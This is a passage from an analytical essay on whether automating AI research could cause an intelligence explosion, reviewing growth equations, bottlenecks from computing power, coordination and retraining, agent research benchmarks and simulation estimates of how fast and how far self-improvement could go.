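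More recent agents still show diminishing returns. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day project in which agents improved a language model after its initial training. The model's score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, but the last six points cost about $8,000. In *Infrathon* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up AI software, runs that had made progress by the halfway point typically gained only another 3% in the second half, although 33 of the 150 runs gained more than 10%. Neither result proves that the agents had hit a ceiling, because returns diminish for people in the growth model too. Testing for a ceiling would require seeing whether people can continue at their usual rate from where the agents stopped.

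METR expected that agents might one day outperform people at every budget, and then the horizon would no longer exist. That may already be happening on short, well-defined problems. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI system wrote all the code. On average, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

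Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions by novelty and found none with an invented component. None of the experts' solutions contained an invention either, and 92% of them only tuned or combined existing methods, so the result does not clearly support the apple-picking model. With 40 hours on a single chip, inventing something new may not be the best way to get a high score. The problems also came with a clear measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.

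### Mathematics and open-ended research

In April 2026, mathematics looked like a good example of the model. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao on the open problems that Paul Erdős left behind. AI had helped solve about fifty, which Tao described as the easiest, and about six hundred remained. He expected the next big advance in AI models to bring a few more within reach.

AI has since solved at least one much harder problem. According to *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample in December that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

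So machines are no longer limited to the problems that mathematicians find easy. This is consistent with the model, which defines a low apple as one that a machine can reach, but that definition also makes the model hard to refute unless somebody measures the machine's reach in advance. The December result shows that z can rise very quickly in a field where computers can check the answers. It is weaker evidence about k, because a proof in pure mathematics does not usually help anyone build a better AI system.

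Much of AI research has no such check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

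The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Neither spent half of its budget for the model. It seems they could reach some of the high apples but could not tell that those were worth the effort. The apple-picking model leaves out this kind of failure, because its robots always recognise an apple when they find one.

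Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the study's core team had also publicly argued that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon (Buntz 2026, *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*). A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways, except that it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not fully test Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model will do on advanced AI research. Kirgis and colleagues also don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended in this way, rather than aimed at improving a known score.

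They did find one possible way to improve the agents' research. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the objections the human experts later made. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. If AI can judge research better than it can do research, developers could use those judgments to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

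## Could computing power or coordination hold automated research back?

If machines could find every kind of idea that people can, then in the basic equation, doubling the number of machines would speed up research by the same proportion no matter how many there already were. A shortage of computing power could prevent this, because AI researchers need it to run experiments that test their ideas. Coordination problems could also prevent it, because millions of AI researchers would have to divide the work and combine the results.

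### Work and experiments

Whitfill and Wu treat research effort as a combination of two inputs. W is the work that people and AI systems do, and X is the computing power available for experiments:

L = [γ X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) W^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ reflects how much experiments matter. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily extra work makes up for too few experiments, instead of how easily one task makes up for another.

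If hardware is fixed, X stays constant, but W keeps growing because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Whether growth then accelerates depends on σ.

| σ | Growth of A accelerates on fixed hardware if |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r is above 1/(1−γ) |
| Below 1 | β is negative |

If σ is above 1, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking more, and the usual condition applies. If σ is 1 and γ is one-half, r has to exceed 2, which is higher than most estimates for AI. If σ is below 1, X sets a ceiling on L, so growth fades as it does with a fixed number of researchers. A negative β would prevent this, but then ideas would be getting easier to find, and human researchers alone could have produced runaway growth.

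The ceiling may be high, though. If experiments account for half of research spending at the start, unlimited work can at most double research effort when σ is 0.5, but the limit rises to 16-fold when σ is 0.8 and about 500-fold when it is 0.9. A σ just below 1 would therefore allow a lot of acceleration before the loop died out.

In practice, computing power also keeps growing. With σ below 1, L eventually grows only as fast as X, so A grows at r times the growth rate of computing power. The same happens in the robot-only regime, where machines of fixed ability arrive at a rate set from outside. A shortage of experiments would therefore turn the self-improving regime back into the robot-only one, although growth could still be as fast as in the earlier examples of that regime.

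### Four companies, two estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing for the research it wants to do. When computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to staff, such a company uses σ% more computing per employee.

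In the baseline version, X is the amount of computing. Its price fell steeply relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that the estimate of σ is 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 allowing for data errors.

But testing an idea on a leading model took far more computing in 2024 than in 2014. In the "frontier experiments" version, X is therefore the number of experiments a company can run at close to full size, which depends on its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its models. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

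Both estimates reflect the same shift in research budgets from wages to computing. If computing was getting cheaper, the shift suggests that companies were replacing labour with computing. If experiments were getting more expensive, the shift suggests that companies had to keep paying for them because labour could not replace them.

Whitfill and Wu note that if the baseline version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate. The estimate did change, which favours the frontier experiments version, but only slightly, because the baseline has better data and both versions could be wrong. The size of training runs, the price of computing and the amount of computing per employee all followed strong trends over the decade, so their effects are hard to separate with only 27 observations.

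The figures for the companies' research computing are also largely guesswork. Whitfill and Wu started from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs they are trying to compare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and experiments took the rest. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor throughout, σ is unaffected, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, either estimate of σ could be badly wrong.

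Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could measure σ directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive, though less so if AI supplied the labour instead of staff. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If they said neither would help much without the other, σ would be close to zero.

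### Making experiments go further

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a set of interviews published in 2026, researchers mentioned possible limits on autonomous AI research in 16 transcripts, and in 11 of these they mentioned computing power. Some regarded computing power as an engineering problem that larger investments would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.

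To show that labour matters, Chan and colleagues imagine the reverse of automation, arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. That is plausible, but it is compatible with a low σ, under which labour can be essential now and still add little once it is abundant. With σ at 0.5 and experiments at half of spending, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort by 82%, while ten times as much labour raises it by only 82%.

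A better reply is that the amount of computing an experiment needs can fall. Whitfill and Wu allow for laboratories that learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. This raises the ceiling on research effort once. To keep raising it, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from even smaller tests.

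AI systems could also choose better experiments. Someone with plenty of time can think through a hundred ideas and test only the most promising. How much this helps depends on whether they can recognise a good idea without testing it. Two of the interviewed researchers thought producing ideas was relatively easy for AI and telling good ones from bad was harder. If so, a larger AI workforce would at first need to run more experiments.

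More efficient software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose each doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is, and growth accelerates if r is above 1. If each doubling of A produced only half a doubling of experiments, σ would matter. With σ below 1, the slower-growing input would limit research effort, and r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

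This works only if a company keeps testing models of roughly the same ability. If it uses every efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead, a full-size experiment needs as much computing power as before. A company could postpone that training and spend a year or two making its existing AI researchers cheaper and faster, which would give it more researchers of the same ability.

### Gains that depend on scale

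Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that the most important results do. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms reduced the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, then tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

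They trained small models and removed one improvement at a time. At that scale, the improvements they tested, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, saved a combined factor of 7.9. (Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.) Including published estimates for untested innovations raised the total to about 76, a small fraction of 22,000.

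Most of the missing savings turned out to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. They extrapolated this trend to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Change | Computing saved at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7-fold |
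| Changes that they treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,400-fold |

More than 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in efficiency came from the two changes that help more at larger scale. For a model trained with a small, fixed amount of computing (10^16 operations), the total gain over the same period could be only about 20-fold.

Scale dependence also makes progress hard to measure. Some transformers use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the model for each piece of text. If developers train such models with ever more computing power, their efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year. Gundlach and colleagues put their efficiency gain over an ordinary transformer at a constant factor of two, which means no annual growth. The value of A in the idea production function therefore depends on which old algorithm one uses as the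 baseline.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using somewhat higher figures for the transformer's advantage, calculates how fast efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 if computing had stayed at 10^18 operations. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, which would reduce r by almost half if the number of researchers were the same. Applying this correction to Chan and colleagues' r of 1.4 gives about 0.75, and growth fades instead of accelerating. Even 0.75 may be too high, because nearly all the remaining progress came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, which can happen only once. The correction is based on just one area of AI, though, while Chan and colleagues averaged over three.

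In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme form of scale dependence, in which a model's capability equals its training computing, T, multiplied by either T or the quality of its algorithms, A, whichever is smaller. If T is 100, capability stops rising at 10,000 once A reaches 100, however much the algorithms improve after that. Doubling T would raise the limit to 40,000. Automating research would then quickly produce algorithms that nobody had enough computing power to benefit from.

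These algorithms would also be hard to discover on small computers, where they might look only modestly useful or even harmful. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a group at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and concluded that the largest had needed a lot of computing to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the group's own experiments seemed to include only one such advance, but agreed that less computing would substantially slow research.

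### Did researchers look only where computing was growing?

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for these findings. Developers expected their computers to keep getting bigger, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on bigger computers. They had little reason to look for ways to get more out of a fixed amount of computing. If hardware stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on the chips it already had, researchers would have a reason to look for such ways and might find many.

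The nanoGPT speedrun gives some support to this, because its contributors achieved their 31-fold speed-up on fixed hardware with a small model. But part of that gain came from tuning the code for particular chips, and part from methods people invented for larger models, so the speedrun does not show that small-scale research can keep up such a pace by itself.

Forethought also argues that scale dependence can make a software explosion more likely. If each increase in computing power makes new algorithms worth finding, a laboratory that automates research with a million times today's computing power might have far more improvements to find than past laboratories did. Results at smaller scales would then be poor evidence for or against an explosion.

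Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so their figures for 2023 rely on a very long extrapolation. They concede that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their study covers only the initial training of language models and stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward success, but finds no conclusive evidence. There is good reason to think past estimates of r are too high for fixed hardware, but it is much less clear how high r would be if researchers set out to work within that limit.

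### Is better data part of the explanation?

Some of the progress these studies attribute to better algorithms may come from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality might account for most software progress. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that efficiency improves about 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year for algorithmic progress in general. If the two figures are comparable, more than half of the progress, measured in doublings of efficiency, depends on changes in data or scale.

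The effect on automated research depends on where the data come from. If AI systems can produce the data themselves, for example as practice problems with answers a computer can check, their research would improve the data too. If only people or the physical world can supply the data, they would limit the loop in the same way as X. Cunningham and colleagues regard filtering the text used for initial training as a one-time gain, but think data for later training might be easier to expand, with AI systems helping to design the practice problems. They also cite research finding that most algorithmic progress lets AI systems learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage of data matter less. One of the interviewed AI researchers saw data as the only possible limit to self-improvement.

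### How many researchers can work at once?

Even with enough computing and data, a larger research workforce might not help. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a second, identical factory doubles output, but a second research team that repeats the first one's work discovers nothing new. Extra researchers help only if they can do different things at the same time and then combine the results.

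The crowding parameter λ allows for some of this, but a constant λ doesn't limit the speed of progress, which is why a thousandfold increase in researchers led to the earlier doubling time of 12 minutes. As a partial remedy, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a growing AI workforce might do the most easily divided research first, so that λ falls as the workforce expands.

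Trammell proposes a stricter limit. At any moment, only so many researchers can work productively with the existing tools and methods. In his example, no number of engineers could double the speed of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and in his model effective research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by this technology, whichever is scarcer.

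If today's methods could make use of only ten times the present number of researchers, the doubling would take about five days instead of 12 minutes. If λ were also 0.6 rather than 1.40, it would take about five weeks.

Growth after that depends on how quickly the limit rises. Trammell describes three cases in words, and a small change to the idea production function reproduces them. Suppose that P, the largest number of researchers who can usefully work at once, rises in proportion to A^p. On fixed hardware, the number of AI researchers is C × A. When this number exceeds P, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(pλ−β), so growth accelerates only if p exceeds 1/r. This condition has the same form as the earlier one for human tasks. The table uses r = 1.5 and λ = 0.6, and assumes that P initially equals the number of AI researchers and that the first doubling of A takes six months.

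| p | Growth of A | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | Accelerates as if there were no limit | 35 months |
| 0.8 | Accelerates, but more slowly | 47 months |
| 2/3 | Steady | 60 months |
| 0.5 | Fades | 84 months |

The first three rows correspond to Trammell's cases. In the third, automation can still make growth much faster, because research effort jumps from the number of human researchers to P. Growth then stays at the new rate.

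So an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but may not be enough. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers usually held back past progress more than a shortage of ways to use them. If he is right, historical data contain little information about p, and even a perfect estimate of r would not be enough to predict whether growth would accelerate.

### Would AI teams coordinate better than people?

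Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can't be divided without limit. The first is that some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten each one. The length of a training round also affects the speed of self-improvement. The second reason is that it's impossible to try everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1, has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store.

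The other reason is that researchers have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to do next. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated system that can develop many ideas, experiments and papers at the same time. Its designers found that this creates their main organisational problem, because the system has to decide which projects to continue, criticise or stop.

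AI systems have some advantages over humans in coordinating research. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, whereas a new human colleague needs years of education and then time to settle in. Copies can also share code and experiment records in a form they can all read immediately. Trammell expects this could produce a large but limited one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. He adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies, and that each can become more capable, which speeds up research without a larger team.

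Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers this lack of variety a severe limitation today, but expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is much easier to change than a brain.

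To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way. Researchers could then improve the tools that coordinate the agents and measure how much that size increases. They would have to separate the effects of crowding from those of running out of easy improvements, which a larger group uses up sooner. The experiment would also be a better test of coordination than of delays from waiting for training runs to finish, because nanoGPT runs are far shorter than those of leading models.

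## How fast and how far could self-improvement go?

Even with enough computing power and perfect coordination, an r above 1 would mean only that growth accelerates on fixed hardware. It would not determine how fast progress becomes or how far it goes before something stops it.

Growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity. Suppose A grew 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times as high, and it would keep rising but remain finite at every later date. A singularity requires A to pass every possible level before a particular date. A very large jump in technology requires neither acceleration nor a singularity. As Ord points out, if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

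### Acceleration without a singularity

In the usual equation, accelerating growth always leads to a singularity, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. In the running example, with r = 1.5 and a first doubling that takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into 46 months.

Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. His counterexample is

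dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, so each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take roughly three months, two months, one and a half months and so on. Growth speeds up without limit, but there is no singularity, because the total time grows in proportion to the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper bound.

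The general test is to add up the time each small gain takes. If dA/dt = f(A), with f(A) always positive, there is a singularity exactly when the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already explored this boundary in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that adding a logarithmic factor to the equation for exponential growth made growth much faster without causing a singularity, but that squaring the logarithm did cause one.

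Ord suggests that A log A could describe a growing population of AI researchers who learn from one another, so that each one's productivity rises with the logarithm of their number. He considers this a narrow possibility, since a little crowding or fishing-out would change the result. Whether growth reaches a singularity also makes little practical difference. In the A log A example, ten doublings take about 18 months and a thousand take 45. Software efficiency could not plausibly double a thousand times, so something else would have to stop the growth in either case.

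Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares the infinities in growth models to those in theories of gravity, which mark where a theory stops applying. He objects to economists' habit of choosing equations that rule out explosive growth, because a model that eventually goes to infinity can still fit the years before it does.

### Improvement in rounds

These equations assume that AI improves continuously. In practice, it improves in rounds. AI systems make discoveries, and developers use those discoveries to build a better system, which begins the next round. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It might be seconds for rewriting the tools and instructions around a model, months for training a new model, and decades for developing a new way to make chips.

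In an early model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, each round of improvement already took less time than the last. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years, and that the speed of this improvement depended on the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. Once there were as many artificial ones as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. In his main example, machines equal to the whole human community cost $100 million, and society spends $10 million a year on more of them. His equations then reach infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the spending, this takes about four and a half years, and with a tenth of it, more than 21.

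Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, but he thought it very likely that the research community would expand a hundredfold within those 11 years. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) built a related model in which knowledge makes computers faster and faster computers produce more knowledge. The model still produced a singularity even when each addition to knowledge improved computers by a smaller percentage than the last, provided the percentage did not shrink too quickly.

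Ord reduces Solomonoff's idea to a simple series. If the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the new machines run the artificial researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years in total.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is a 16-fold increase each year. At the four-year mark, it is 32 times its starting level instead of infinite.

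Bigger gains in each round can't produce a singularity if the rounds don't get shorter. Suppose every round takes three months, and A doubles in the first round, quadruples in the second, rises eightfold in the third, and so on. It would rise about a thousandfold in the first year and about 70-billion-fold in two years. Growth accelerates enormously, but A is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of rounds have happened and each adds a finite amount. Ord proves that a singularity in this setting requires the lengths of the rounds to add up to a finite total while the gains add up to infinity. Adding the same amount in every round is enough if the rounds shorten quickly enough.

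This requirement is easy to miss when growth is expressed in doubling times. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, which had a singularity after 19 months, software quality would be doubling about every 15 hours by the time it had improved a millionfold. Developers could follow that path only if rounds took hours or if each round brought a great many doublings. Training a leading model currently takes about three months.

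A delay that lengthens every step by a similar proportion matters less than a minimum generation time. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses two sources of delay. Today's AI systems learn existing methods from a vast amount of human writing, but there will be no such writing about methods that AI invents. And once AI surpasses human experts, developers can no longer get better training data by paying experts to produce it. Forethought argues that these problems would lengthen each step by a similar proportion. If every round in Ord's series took 50% longer, the total would be six years instead of four, and there would still be a singularity. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time a software explosion takes, though this is a judgment about future methods rather than a measurement.

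### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. He describes another path self-improvement might take. While people do the research, A grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, generations get shorter and growth accelerates. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, assuming each generation still improves A by the same percentage. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

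If each round improves A by 10%, for example, shortening the rounds from a year to a week turns growth of 10% a year into 142-fold growth a year. Growth is super-exponential only while the rounds are getting shorter. Measurements taken during that period could look like the start of a singularity, but whether there is one depends on what happens at every higher level of A, which nobody could have measured yet.

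Self-improvement might also stop well below the limits of intelligence itself. Even the best possible neural network may be far less efficient than the best possible algorithm, and the available training data may lack some kinds of knowledge. Progress could stall because of weaknesses in the AI system that started the process. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to the summary of his July 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin.

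### When infinity is harmless

A measure can reach a singularity, where it becomes infinite, without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If an AI system fails at 10% of tasks and this rate falls by one percentage point a month, its reliability rises steadily from 90% to its limit of 100% over ten months. But the average number of tasks between failures rises from 10 to 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten.

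An infinite score on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task tested, but the system might still be uncreative or slow to learn from new examples. Infinite software efficiency would not guarantee superhuman ability at everything either. Ord doubts that current methods could turn unlimited computing power into skill at tasks whose results are hard to grade.

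The choice of scale can also change whether growth appears to accelerate. Chess ratings rise by a fixed number of points whenever a player's odds of winning rise by a fixed factor, so the same progress can look linear in rating points and exponential in odds. But a logarithmic scale cannot remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

### How much progress could fit into a year?

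For planning, the size of the jump probably matters more than whether the equation has a singularity. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated it by simulating software progress on fixed hardware. They start when AI can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Each simulation draws its assumptions at random from these ranges:

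| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling on software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Crowding parameter, λ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden assume that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to research, which halves the values of r and λ. Growth still accelerates if the halved value of r is above 1.

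Davidson and Houlden's simple model of research gives an initial 15-fold speed-up. Because of crowding, 30 times as many researchers make progress only 2.8 times as fast, while researchers who think 30 times as fast make it 5.5 times as fast. Small surveys of AI researchers led to figures between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

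They start from an estimate of r for computer vision, which is 1.4. They raise it to 4 to include better capabilities and improvements made after training, then lower it to 1.2, mainly because experiments and hardware would stop growing and the easiest improvements would be gone. The result is close to the original estimate, but both adjustments are so large that small changes to them could put r on either side of 1.

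In the simulations, r also falls by the same amount with each doubling of software, reaching zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress then slows. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for the first 72% of them.

Davidson and Houlden measure the outcome in years of overall AI progress at recent rates. About three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. They assume that software produced half of recent progress and hardware the other half, so achieving three years of overall progress in one year requires software to progress at six times its recent rate. The last column of the table shows what the probabilities would be if software progress kept its initial speed, without accelerating, slowing or reaching a ceiling.

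| Progress at recent rates | Probability in the simulations | Probability at a constant initial speed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the initial speed-up alone gives almost the same probabilities as the whole model. The feedback loop matters mainly for the most concentrated bursts of progress. A large jump is therefore plausible even if r is slightly below 1, but its estimated probability relies heavily on a few surveys and a simple model of research.

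### The guess about the ceiling

Software efficiency must have some limit, because no program running on a pocket calculator will ever match a human expert. Davidson and Houlden start with human learning to guess how far away that limit is. They assume that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, compared with about 10^24 in 30 years of human brain activity. AI training could then become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at a factor of 100 to 1 million.

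They then list ways to improve on human learning, such as better teaching material, learning rules that a brain cannot physically implement, and direct communication between copies. The largest gain comes from a rule of thumb for language models, which implies that the brain receives far too little data for its size. Correcting that might improve efficiency 10-fold to 100,000-fold. Multiplying all the gains together gives between 4 and 14 factors of ten, and they lower the upper figure to 10 in case some gains overlap.

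Nobody has observed gains anywhere near the top of this range. Even the disputed estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 is just over four factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden call the ceiling a "massive remaining uncertainty". Applying a rule for language models to the brain is especially speculative.

The ceiling hardly affects the chance of three years' progress in one year, because even the lowest ceiling allows six. It matters much more for the chance of ten years' progress in one year. Recent AI progress has been worth about a factor of ten a year, so ten years' progress is impossible in the 40% of simulations where the ceiling is fewer than ten factors of ten away. The probability is 18% across all simulations and about 30% across those with higher ceilings. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a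 whole year without a radically new approach, but this follows directly from their assumption that the ceiling allows at most 16 years of progress.

In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually over five years. This version starts earlier, with a median r of 1.7 and a ceiling three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises to 32%, while the chance of fitting three years into one barely changes.

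### Time to train new models

Some software improvements can't help with research until developers train a new model. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this retraining slows acceleration. Under its median assumptions, software efficiency would have to double about five times for the pace of progress to double if no retraining were needed. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, because training time must also halve. Developers can halve it by using one doubling of efficiency to finish sooner instead of building a more capable model. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

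This assumes that training has been getting shorter all along. If AI research became fully automated while a training run still took 100 days, the delay would be much greater. In one of Forethought's rough simulations, retraining then raises the time to a singularity from five months to 16. With initial runs of 30 days, it roughly doubles the time. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs get shorter first or improvements that don't require retraining are large.

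When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their own model, none of their probabilities changed by more than two percentage points. They too assume that training time can halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, and they think their initial speed-up already accounts for training. But at their median starting speed, software doubles every 11 days, or almost nine times during a 100-day training run. That is possible only if most of the early gains come from improvements developers can make to an existing model, such as better tools, further training or cheaper ways to run it.

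## Where are the transition points, and has AI research passed one?

Davidson and Houlden's simulations begin when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company. AI cannot do this yet, but AI companies already use it in most of their research, and some people say that self-improvement has begun. Whether they are right depends on which of the term's several meanings they are using.

### Four thresholds

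Definitions in Cunningham and colleagues' paper help to keep the possible thresholds apart:

1. AI helps with AI research at all. This creates a feedback loop, but most technologies have one. Engineers have long used computers to design computers.
2. AI matches human researchers at equal cost. Working alone, it can make improvements at least as good as theirs for the same money.
3. AI does all the research. A company could pass the second threshold years before this one, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly.
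4. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining, so that it no longer depends on growth in outside inputs.

AI research passed the first threshold long ago. It has passed the second on some well-defined tasks, such as designing experiments to raise a known score, where the best models already beat experts at a fraction of the cost. It has not passed the second for research in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. The third threshold is further off. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September account of its own work, people at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

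The fourth threshold, lasting acceleration, can come before the third, full automation. With r at 1.5 and σ at 1, growth starts to accelerate once AI does two-thirds of the tasks. But full automation doesn't guarantee lasting acceleration, because ideas get harder to find. With r at 0.75, AI that does all the research on fixed hardware improves more and more slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This definition matches the third threshold, so a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in this sense without any lasting acceleration.

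### A condition that companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues express the fourth threshold in quantities that AI companies could estimate. Growth accelerates only if a 1% rise in software efficiency, A, raises the flow of new ideas, dA/dt, by more than 1%.

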